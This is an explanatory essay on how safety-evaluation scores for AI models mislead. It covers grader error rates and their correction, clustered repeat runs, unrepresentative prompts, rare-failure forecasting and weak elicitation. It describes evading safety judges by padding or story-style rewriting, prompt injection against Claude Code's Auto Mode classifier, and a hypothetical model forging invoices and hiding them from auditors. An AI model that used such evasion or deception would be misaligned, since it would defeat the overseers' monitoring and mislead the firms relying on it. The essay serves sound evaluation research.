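An accountant who reads M's transcripts is mainly checking the grader, which reduced 1,000 long records of bookkeeping to a score of four. Evaluators can estimate how many forgeries the grader missed and correct the score, but they need to measure the grader's error rates on M's own transcripts. Error rates measured on another model can make the corrected score less accurate than the raw one.

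### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string match, which searches the output for particular words. A check of the final state covers what the model left behind, such as the ledger entries when the run ends, but not its text output. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. Evaluators can also give a general-purpose language model a written rule, as in the ledger test, or pay people to read the outputs. Researchers often call a classifier or language model used as a grader a judge. One task can have several graders, as Anthropic's engineers point out.

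Any of these can err toward a pass or toward a fail, as some invented examples from the ledger test show.

| Grader | Error toward a pass | Error toward a fail |
|---|---|---|
| String match for "invoice created" | M calls the forgery a "replacement document" | M writes "no invoice created" |
| Check of the final ledger | M forges an invoice, emails it to the auditor and then deletes it | M puts the payment in a holding account, which is honest but missing from the list of acceptable endings |
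| Classifier | The forgery looks unlike any in the training examples | An honest note to the auditor contains the word "fraud" |
| Language model with a rule | M buries one forged entry in a long, tidy summary | The grader takes an ordinary correcting entry for a forgery |
| Person | The reader is tired and skims | The reader doesn't know the firm's bookkeeping conventions |

A grader's errors have the opposite effect in a capability test, where M passes by failing at the task. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking problem on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had expected. The grader recorded this as a failure. In a test for a dangerous ability, a grader that can't recognise an unexpected success makes the model look safer than it is.

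*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and found large errors that both understated and overstated performance. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and some of its graders looked for particular elements in the code of live websites. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke, and the benchmark understated one leading agent's success there by 28 percentage points. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, the agent had to make a database pause, but the grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log. An agent could put the command anywhere and get credit for an attack that had not worked, which overstated agents' performance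 by 32.5 percent. In a safety evaluation, overstating an agent's abilities like this would cause a false alarm, which somebody would probably investigate, but understating them as OSWorld did would produce a pass.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38 percent of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

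An agent that does nothing can pass 38 percent of the airline tasks because those tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and decline. The grader counts the task as a success if the booking records are unchanged at the end, as they always are when the agent does nothing. Only 6 percent of the retail tasks are impossible, so doing nothing would be a poor strategy there. The 38 percent therefore reflects the mix of tasks in the airline section, but it does show that an agent can get a respectable score in that section without knowing anything about airline tickets.

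This fault matters more in tests of disposition, because many of them pass a model for not doing something. M can't forge an invoice in a run that crashes. If 300 of the 1,000 runs crash and M forges an invoice in 1.2 percent of the other 700, a grader that flags every forgery will still flag only about eight runs, which is within the limit of ten. A grader that treats an empty or broken response as a refusal has the same effect. Evaluators can avoid this error by recording such runs as invalid and leaving them out of the total.

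Evaluators can also require a system to accomplish something in order to pass. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) describes a public competition for systems that find brain tumours in scans. The organisers first planned to penalise a system for labelling normal tissue as a tumour, but a system could have got a perfect score by always answering "no tumour", so they also had to require it to find the tumours. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic similarly asks researchers who study how AI affects its users to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. In the ledger test, M would have to report the missing invoice and finish the rest of the accounts. Running an empty agent through the harness before M takes little effort, and if the empty agent passes, the pass line is too low.

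### Correcting the score

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses the test's sensitivity and its specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative).

The outputs that a grader flags are a mixture of harmful ones it caught and harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

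observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 1.0 percent of a model's outputs and the limit is 2 percent, which looks like a comfortable pass. The evaluators then try the grader on outputs that they have labelled by hand, and find a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.999. The corrected rate is

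(0.010 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.399 = 0.0226,

or about 2.3 percent, so the model fails. In 100,000 outputs, about 2,256 would be harmful. The grader would catch 902 of them and wrongly flag 98 harmless ones, which adds up to the 1,000 it reported. With this specificity, the pass survives only if the grader catches more than about 45 percent of harmful outputs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. This removes the false alarms, which suits the study's purpose of finding out whether published attacks on models work as often as their inventors report. But it doesn't add back the harm that the judge missed. In the example, the precision is 902 out of 1,000, so this method would lower the rate from 1.0 to 0.9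 percent and make a model that should fail look slightly safer.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is only as accurate as the error rates put into it. If the evaluators estimated the sensitivity of 0.40 from 50 harmful outputs, of which the grader caught 20, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.26 to 0.55. The corrected rate could then be between 1.6 and 3.4 percent, even before allowing for sampling error in the original 1.0 percent, so the evaluators can't tell whether the model passed. The uncertainty grows as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the grader flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, the formula divides by zero, and the score contains no information about the model.

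The formula can also give an impossible answer. M's four flags are 0.4 percent of its runs, so with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99, its corrected rate would be minus 1.5 percent. It is common to report such a result as zero, but doing so hides evidence that the assumed specificity may be wrong. A grader with a specificity of 0.99 would flag about ten runs even if M were perfectly honest, and the chance of four or fewer flags is only about 3 percent. The specificity on M's transcripts is therefore probably higher than 0.99. An overestimate of sensitivity is harder to notice, because it makes the corrected rate too low but still plausible.

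### How often model judges are wrong

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four freely available safety judges on 100 model responses, half of which a majority of three human readers had labelled harmful. A language model then rewrote the responses in other styles without changing the content. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the original ones, so any change in a judge's verdicts was due to style. Verdicts changed most when the responses read like stories.

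| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: as stories | Harmless responses flagged: original | Harmless responses flagged: as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four graders missed more harm in the stories and also raised fewer false alarms, and both changes pushed the score toward a pass. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's 2 percent miss rate reflects a single missed response. Its true miss rate on such responses could be as high as 11 percent.

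WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it missed all 50 harmful ones when Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after them. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12 to 94 percent as they appended longer harmless passages. They intended this as an attack on the judge, but a long agent transcript has a similar shape without any attack, since one forged invoice may sit among forty steps of honest bookkeeping. A grader that evaluators have checked only on short answers might therefore do badly in the ledger test.

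*A Coin Flip for Safety* has far more human labels, 6,642. It attacked four open models in five ways, using 100 harmful requests, and compared human ratings of the responses with the verdicts of four judges, two of which Eiras and colleagues had also tested. It concluded that the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. The selection of responses makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. The study first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on every response, and people rated only the ones it flagged. They considered 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless. StrongREJECT had already misclassified the harmless ones, so it isn't surprising that other judges did too. People never rated the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show how often such judges miss harm in general.

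Most of the errors it did find would make a model look more dangerous than it is. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge considers most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses, and the attack will appear to have worked. The researchers found that many attacks owed part of their reported success to mistakes like this. A company could benefit from the reverse process. If it keeps adjusting M until the grader stops flagging problems, it may end up with a version whose forgeries the grader can't detect.

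Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warned in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that unreliable evaluation would be a bigger problem for language models than in earlier research on attacks against AI systems. Testing a language model takes more computation and a more complicated series of steps, and they found bias and noise at several of those steps. Correcting for the grader's errors deals with only one step.

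Comparing two models doesn't necessarily cancel the grader's errors either. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 language models to judge which of two sources was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. If M's new version apologises more than the old one, such a judge could rank it as safer even if it behaves the same way. Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Combining several judges' verdicts brought the results closer to human judgement, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to wording.

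Many of the judges in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for current graders. Stronger models probably do better on plain cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

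These figures measure agreement with another model, which can itself miss harm. If the stronger classifier catches 80 percent of harmful conversations, and the self-assessment catches 78 percent of those and none of the others, the self-assessment's real sensitivity is 62 percent. It may well catch some of the others, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. They use it to monitor real conversations, where a false-positive rate of 1 percent is tolerable because people can review whatever it flags. In the ledger test, the same rate would give a perfectly honest M a 42 percent chance of exceeding the limit of ten flags.

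### Error rates borrowed from another model

The figures for the HarmBench classifier show what can happen when evaluators measure a grader's errors on one model's outputs and use them to correct another's. Suppose they measure them on a model that writes like the original responses, and get a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.78. They then test a second model, which writes in a storytelling style and gives harmful responses 30 percent of the time. On stories, the classifier's sensitivity is 0.64 and its specificity is 0.86, so it flags

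0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.14 = 0.29,

or 29 percent. The evaluators apply the error rates they have:

(0.29 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.66 = 0.11.

The raw score was almost exactly right, because the missed harm and the false alarms happened to cancel out. The correction changed it to 11 percent, little more than a third of the true rate. The formula assumes that the grader behaves the same way on both models, and the evaluators could not have discovered from the second model's score that it didn't.

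*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives three reasons why a judge that agreed well with people when its developers tested it may do badly later: the model being judged changes, attacks distort the model's writing, or the subject matter changes, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. A company that trains a new version of M changes the model, and might unintentionally change its writing style too.

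The evaluators therefore need error rates from M itself, so they have to read a random sample of M's transcripts, including those that the grader left unflagged. People often skip the unflagged ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so because the great majority of attacks fail, and paying people to confirm thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But reading only the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but it can't reveal forgeries that the grader missed.

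The ledger test is small enough to check. Suppose that all four flagged runs contain real forgeries. M is then over its limit if at least seven of the 996 unflagged runs also contain forgeries. If the accountant reads 50 unflagged transcripts chosen at random, she has about a 30 percent chance of finding any of the seven, and if she reads 350, about a 95 percent chance. Reading 350 would take perhaps a week or two, which seems reasonable before a company gives M the accounts of thousands of firms. Random reading is less practical when the limit is one in 100,000. Evaluators then have to choose transcripts that seem likely to contain a forgery, or rely on planted models, whose forgeries may be easier for the grader to recognise than M's.

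### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people also disagree with one another. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluating language technology, published between 1981 and 2024. Doubts about human labels recur in these papers because annotators make mistakes, differ in expertise, and sometimes label ambiguous texts. A critic could conclude that a grader has no true error rate, only a rate of disagreement with whichever people the evaluators hired.

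How serious this is depends on what the grader is asked to judge. Eiras and colleagues got nearly perfect agreement on whether responses were harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a check of 90 of the labels from hired readers found 95 percent agreement. Agreement was much lower in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where experienced researchers judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the final 92 pairs included only judgements in which they had expressed strong confidence. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

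Even rare labelling mistakes matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose M forges an invoice in 20 of its 1,000 runs. The accountant recognises all 20 but also mislabels 10 honest runs as forged, an error rate of about 1 percent. The grader flags eight of the real forgeries and nothing else. Its true sensitivity is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent, but measured against the accountant's labels it is 8 out of 30, or 27 percent. Using 27 percent, the correction gives M a forgery rate of 3 percent instead of 2, which is the share of runs this accountant would have called forged. If the labels come from a stronger model, the correction likewise estimates the share that model would have flagged.

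The critic is therefore right that the corrected rate depends on the labeller, but some labels are less arbitrary than others. Some of the accountant's mistakes are factual. The evaluators built the simulated firm and know which payments have no invoice, so they can check her label against their records. The second half of the grader's rule, about hiding the gap from the auditor, requires more judgement. If M mentions the missing invoice on page nine of an attachment, two competent accountants could agree on everything M did and still disagree about whether it hid anything.

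*A Coin Flip for Safety* had to make a similar choice. It counted a response as harmful if the model complied with a harmful request, even if the compliance was partial and heavily caveated or the instructions would not have worked. Someone who cared only about usable instructions would have labelled some of the same responses harmless. Neither standard is wrong, but the judges' error rates would differ between them.

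In Anthropic's November 2026 guidance, a safety evaluation addresses the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Such an evaluation covers requests for harmful material and innocent requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A grader that only checks for dangerous-sounding text can't determine whether the model did the right thing, because a correct dose and a fatal one may differ by a single digit. The guidance also treats harm as a matter of degree, including how likely a response makes it and how severe it would be. A grader that only flags or doesn't flag a response loses this information and counts ten trivial lapses the same as ten disasters.

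A model judge may not follow the standard it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them new information about the context and differing definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A grader might, for example, keep flagging invoices as forgeries after the evaluators had explained that the firm had agreed to write them on its supplier's behalf. It might also ignore a firm's rule against something most firms allow, and that error would help M pass. Evaluators can check for this by giving the grader the same transcript under two different rules and seeing whether its verdict changes.

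When competent people still disagree, the company can calculate M's rate under both a strict and a lenient standard. If M is within the limit under both, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the strict accountant counts fourteen bad runs and the lenient one six, reading more transcripts won't settle whether M stayed within a limit of ten. The company has to decide how openly M must report a missing invoice, and it should do so before it sees the score, because afterwards it will know which answer lets it sell the model.

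## Whether the choice of prompts produced the pass

Even with a perfect grader, the company would know only how M behaved in the 200 scenarios its evaluators wrote. To predict M's behaviour in real firms, the company has to assume that the evaluators ran enough scenarios and that those scenarios resemble the situations M will encounter. Running more scenarios of the same kind can make up for a small sample, but it can't make the sample representative.

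A small sample usually produces a pass when the behaviour is rare. A model that forges an invoice once in 1,000 runs has an 82 percent chance of forging none in 200. Unrepresentative scenarios can also mislead. Evaluators often choose unusually hard prompts, which can make M look worse than it would in ordinary use, but they may also leave out the situations in which it forges invoices.

### How much a clean record shows

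Suppose M forged nothing in n independent runs. If its true chance of forging is p per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent, because any higher rate would produce 1,000 clean runs less than 5 percent of the time.

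If M met a missing invoice 100,000 times a year, a limit of 0.3 percent would allow up to 300 forgeries a year. The evaluators would need 300,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one in 100,000.

Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. In the ledger test, thoroughness depends on the grader. If it catches only 40 percent of forgeries, 1,000 runs without a flag give an upper limit of 0.75 percent rather than 0.3 percent. The limit is also not an estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that using the rule to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

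### Why repeats are not new scenarios

The ledger test's 1,000 runs cover only 200 scenarios, each run five times. If M reports the gap the first time it sees a scenario, it will probably report it the next four times too, so the repeats add less information than four new scenarios would.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. It tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, running each request 25 times with a basic safety instruction. Of the 7,825 responses, 46 were failures, all from six requests. If every response had been equally likely to fail, the failures would have come from about 43 requests.

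Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The StrongREJECT results imply a ρ of at least about 0.3. With that value, the ledger test's 1,000 runs are worth about 450 independent ones, and a clean record would give a limit of about 0.7 percent.

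Repeats can still reveal failures that a single run misses. The first five responses to each StrongREJECT request exposed failures on four of the six requests that could fail. Without the safety instruction, five responses per request exposed failures on 36 requests, and 25 responses exposed failures on 57. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise found that several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts when it ran each prompt only three times. For a fixed number of runs, however, evaluators will estimate M's overall failure rate better from 1,000 different scenarios than from 200 scenarios run five times each.

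Some runs add no evidence because they could not have failed. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, studied a grader for computer code rather than a safety test. They took 281 code changes that the grader had accepted and ran it on them again with its internet access turned off. The grader rejected none, which would suggest an upper limit of about 1 percent on the rejection rate. But turning off the internet did not change the set-up for 222 of the changes, so only 59 could have revealed a problem, and the limit was 4.95 percent. Those 59 changes came from only 25 programming tasks. If only the tasks are independent, up to 11.29 percent of tasks could have had a rejection. The ledger test would have the same weakness if only ten of its scenarios put M under real pressure.

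### Claude Code's Auto Mode

A test from August 2026 shows how much these assumptions can matter. In the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews each action before the agent takes it, so the user doesn't have to approve it. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen in advance. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models, which Anthropic reported as an attack success rate of 0.00 percent.

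The upper limit on the success rate of single attempts is 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts count as independent, and 4.2 percent if only the 72 scenarios do. The higher figure is cautious because it limits the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

The test could detect a vulnerable agent. On the same scenarios, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83 percent of the time with OpenAI's own automatic review on. This is good evidence that the harness worked. The pass is weaker evidence that Auto Mode worked, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With no additional safeguards, attacks against them succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time. At that rate, a model with a useless Auto Mode would have had about an even chance of stopping all 720 attempts.

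The day after the announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, said he wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported that targeted attempts succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of a small sample.

Neither limit excludes that result, because both apply only to attacks from the same distribution as the 72 scenarios. The commissioned test used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attackers had not tailored them to the models under test. Ten thousand more attacks of that kind would have lowered both limits without showing how Auto Mode performs against an attacker who studies the current product.

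In Anthropic's other tests of Auto Mode, the classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in a study with paid testers and 7 percent of a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. These tests measured the classifier alone, whereas Trajectory Labs' attacks also had to get past the model. Anthropic warned that the 7 percent was not the miss rate on real traffic. All three figures can be correct because each describes a different set of inputs.

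### Wording and setting

Small differences between the test and real use can also change the score. In the StrongREJECT experiment, removing the basic safety instruction raised the failure rate from 0.6 to 6.2 percent for the same model and the same 313 requests. If customers can write their own instructions for M, a pass under the company's instructions may not hold under theirs.

Most benchmarks use only one wording of each request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) argues that such benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a slight rewording would change its answer. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) extends the criticism to harmful requests. It tested translations of requests into other languages, as well as English rewordings made by translating requests into a distant language,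 such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. A separate check compared each new version with the original, because a version that changes the meaning is a different test.

Evaluators who reword the test prompts have to make sure that the grader isn't causing any difference in the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the grader's instructions and changed nothing else. Depending on the version, the grader called between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Across the six models, most of the variation came from changes in the surface wording of the instructions. Evaluators should therefore keep the grader's instructions the same while they reword the test prompts, and someone should read a sample of the new responses.

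The mix of prompts can change the result even if M's behaviour in each situation stays the same. Suppose M forges invoices in 0.1 percent of runs in English and 3 percent of runs in Portuguese. If the test is 95 percent English and 5 percent Portuguese, M's overall rate is about 0.25 percent and it passes. If real use is 60 percent English and 40 percent Portuguese, the overall rate is about 1.3 percent, which is over the limit. The length of the test jobs can also change the result, because a model that starts cutting corners after a hundred steps will look honest in a test that stops after forty.

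Evaluators who know the real mix of prompts can reweight the results, but they need enough runs in each group. If only 50 runs are in Portuguese, finding no forgeries among them still leaves an upper limit of 6 percent on the forgery rate in that language.

OpenAI tries to get the mix of prompts right by replaying earlier conversations through a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) evaluated this method on GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private logs, but the study also found that simulations based on public collections of chats were informative. Replayed conversations may also look less artificial to the model than prompts written for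 a test. The method still assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is doubtful if the new model can do tasks that the old one couldn't.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even a representative sample will miss very rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict these failures from a test in which none occurred.

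Jones and colleagues estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt leads to the bad behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 can still look safe every time someone tries it. To see how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases, the researchers transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. They then extend the line to the number of prompts they expect in deployment.

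In an invented example, the evaluators find that the worst prompt in a typical hundred makes M forge an invoice once in 10,000 runs, and the worst in a thousand does so once in 1,000 runs. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in prompts shrank the exponent by a quarter. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter.

| Prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt produces a forgery | Source |
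|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | about 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | about 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | about 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Evaluators who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no forgeries. But among a million prompts, they should expect to find at least one prompt that produces a forgery in about 1 of every 18 runs.

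Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In the misuse tests, their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than just the worst ones. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but a clean record alone provides no forecast of the worst prompt's probability.

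The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough for the ten worst prompts to show the trend. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts were for deployments a thousand times the size of the test, and real deployments can be much larger.

Measuring the probabilities is also difficult. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. But M can forge an invoice in too many ways over forty steps for evaluators to do the same, so they would have to run each scenario repeatedly, thousands of times if the probability is near 1 in 1,000. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by sampling, they took at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts.

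A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used 30 percent of a set of StrongREJECT prompts to forecast the risk from the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were reliable. But the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the study split it at random, so nearly every request would have appeared in both parts. This makes the forecast much easier than predicting how a model will respond to new kinds of request.

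Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating. For example, they might keep the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and then keep the worst tenth of those. After three such stages, the remaining prompts represent one in a thousand of the original distribution. This lets them estimate how common bad prompts are, which an ordinary search for attacks doesn't do. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive responses, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts from another model's internal representation of words, so they call the resulting probabilities "controlled reference measures" and not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

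### When the model has seen the prompts

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which may include published test prompts and discussions of the right answers. A model that has learned to behave well on those prompts may pass a test of disposition without behaving well elsewhere. In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked prompts will more often cause a false alarm than a false pass, because a model that has memorised the solution will look more capable than it is.

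Suppose 150 of the 200 ledger scenarios had appeared online before the company trained M, and all four forgeries occurred in the other 50. Those 50 scenarios account for 250 runs, so M's forgery rate on unfamiliar scenarios is 1.6 percent, which is over the limit, although its overall rate is 0.4 percent. The company can check for this by writing new scenarios to the same specification and comparing the scores. A much worse score on the new scenarios suggests leakage, provided they aren't harder.

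If the company repeatedly changes M in response to its score, it may gradually fix M's behaviour in those 200 scenarios and nowhere else, even though the prompts are private and M never trained on them. Apollo's work on Auto Mode included a check for this. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, while missing about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reasonably took this as evidence that the changes had done more than block the attacks Apollo had shared.

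### What a fixed set of prompts is good for

Replacing the prompts for every test makes leakage less likely but scores harder to compare. If the old version of M scored 0.8 percent on last year's scenarios and the new version scores 0.4 percent on this year's, the new scenarios may just be easier. Giving both versions the same scenarios rules out that explanation. Eshra and colleagues defend a fixed distribution for this reason, although they found that the probability of failure varied substantially between distributions.

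Clustering also affects comparisons. The 5.83 percent success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review is 42 successes in 720 attempts. Because each scenario ran ten times, those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios. If they did, the comparison with Claude would rest on five scenarios, and by a standard test, two equally secure agents would differ by at least that much about 6 percent of the time by chance. If the successes were spread over twenty scenarios, the evidence would be very strong. A published comparison should therefore report how many scenarios and how many runs each model failed.

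Near-duplicates can distort a ranking as well. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, combined scores from many benchmarks and then added copies of some of those benchmarks. When every entry had equal weight, the copies moved models an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. Similarly, if sixty of the ledger scenarios are variations on one unpaid plumber, the version of M that handles plumbers better will have an advantage.

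A fair comparison on a fixed set of prompts is evidence that one model behaves better than another on similar prompts, but it doesn't give either model's failure rate in real use. A company can roughly estimate the new model's rate if it already has a record of how often the older model failed in real use. Suppose audits of real firms found that the old version of M forged one invoice in 500 opportunities, and the new version forges half as often on the same private scenarios. One in 1,000 is then a reasonable first estimate for the new version, as long as customers use it in much the same way. A company releasing its first bookkeeping model has no such record.

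## Whether weak elicitation or a faulty test environment produced the pass

A company may also want to know what M could do for someone who wanted it to misbehave. In the capability version of the ledger test, M passes if it fools the audit software in fewer than 2 percent of attempts. A low score is reassuring only if a determined fraudster couldn't get M to fool the software much more often than the evaluators did. The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators can get a model to do and what such a user could.

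Errors from weak elicitation nearly always favor a pass, because evaluators can't draw out an ability that M lacks unless they give it the answer. Faults in the test environment, however, can raise or lower a capability score, and a single fault can make a model look both less able and worse behaved than it is.

### What can hold a score down

The layout of a question can change a model's score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports how several models scored on the same multiple-choice science questions in two formats. One format showed only the question, and the model's answer was the option it rated most probable as a continuation. The other listed the options with letters, and the model had to pick a letter. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 50.1 percent without the list and 72.4 percent with it.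 Falcon-7B scored 40.2 percent without the list and 25.9 percent with it, about the same as guessing among four options.

No single format was best for every model, so evaluators who used one format for fairness would have underestimated at least one model. Trying several formats and keeping each model's best score is safer. The models tested were small and answered harmless questions, and format may matter much less for current models.

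A few failed attempts at a long task don't show that a model can't do it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a person about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the result for Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, something no earlier model had done. If its true success rate was 30 percent, evaluators had a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail if they tried once, and a 34 percent chance of seeing only failures if they tried three times. Even ten failures in a row would not have ruled out a success rate of 25 percent.

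Counting steps can give earlier warning than counting complete takeovers. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A score based only on takeovers would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step.

Short budgets hide abilities that depend on persistence. In an incident described below, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software registry. It couldn't get a phone number, tried several ways to find money for one without success, and eventually opened the account by another route. A harness that stopped it after the first few setbacks would have recorded that it couldn't open an account. In a test of disposition, a short budget can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, warn that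 they may have understated one model's misconduct because it ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs.

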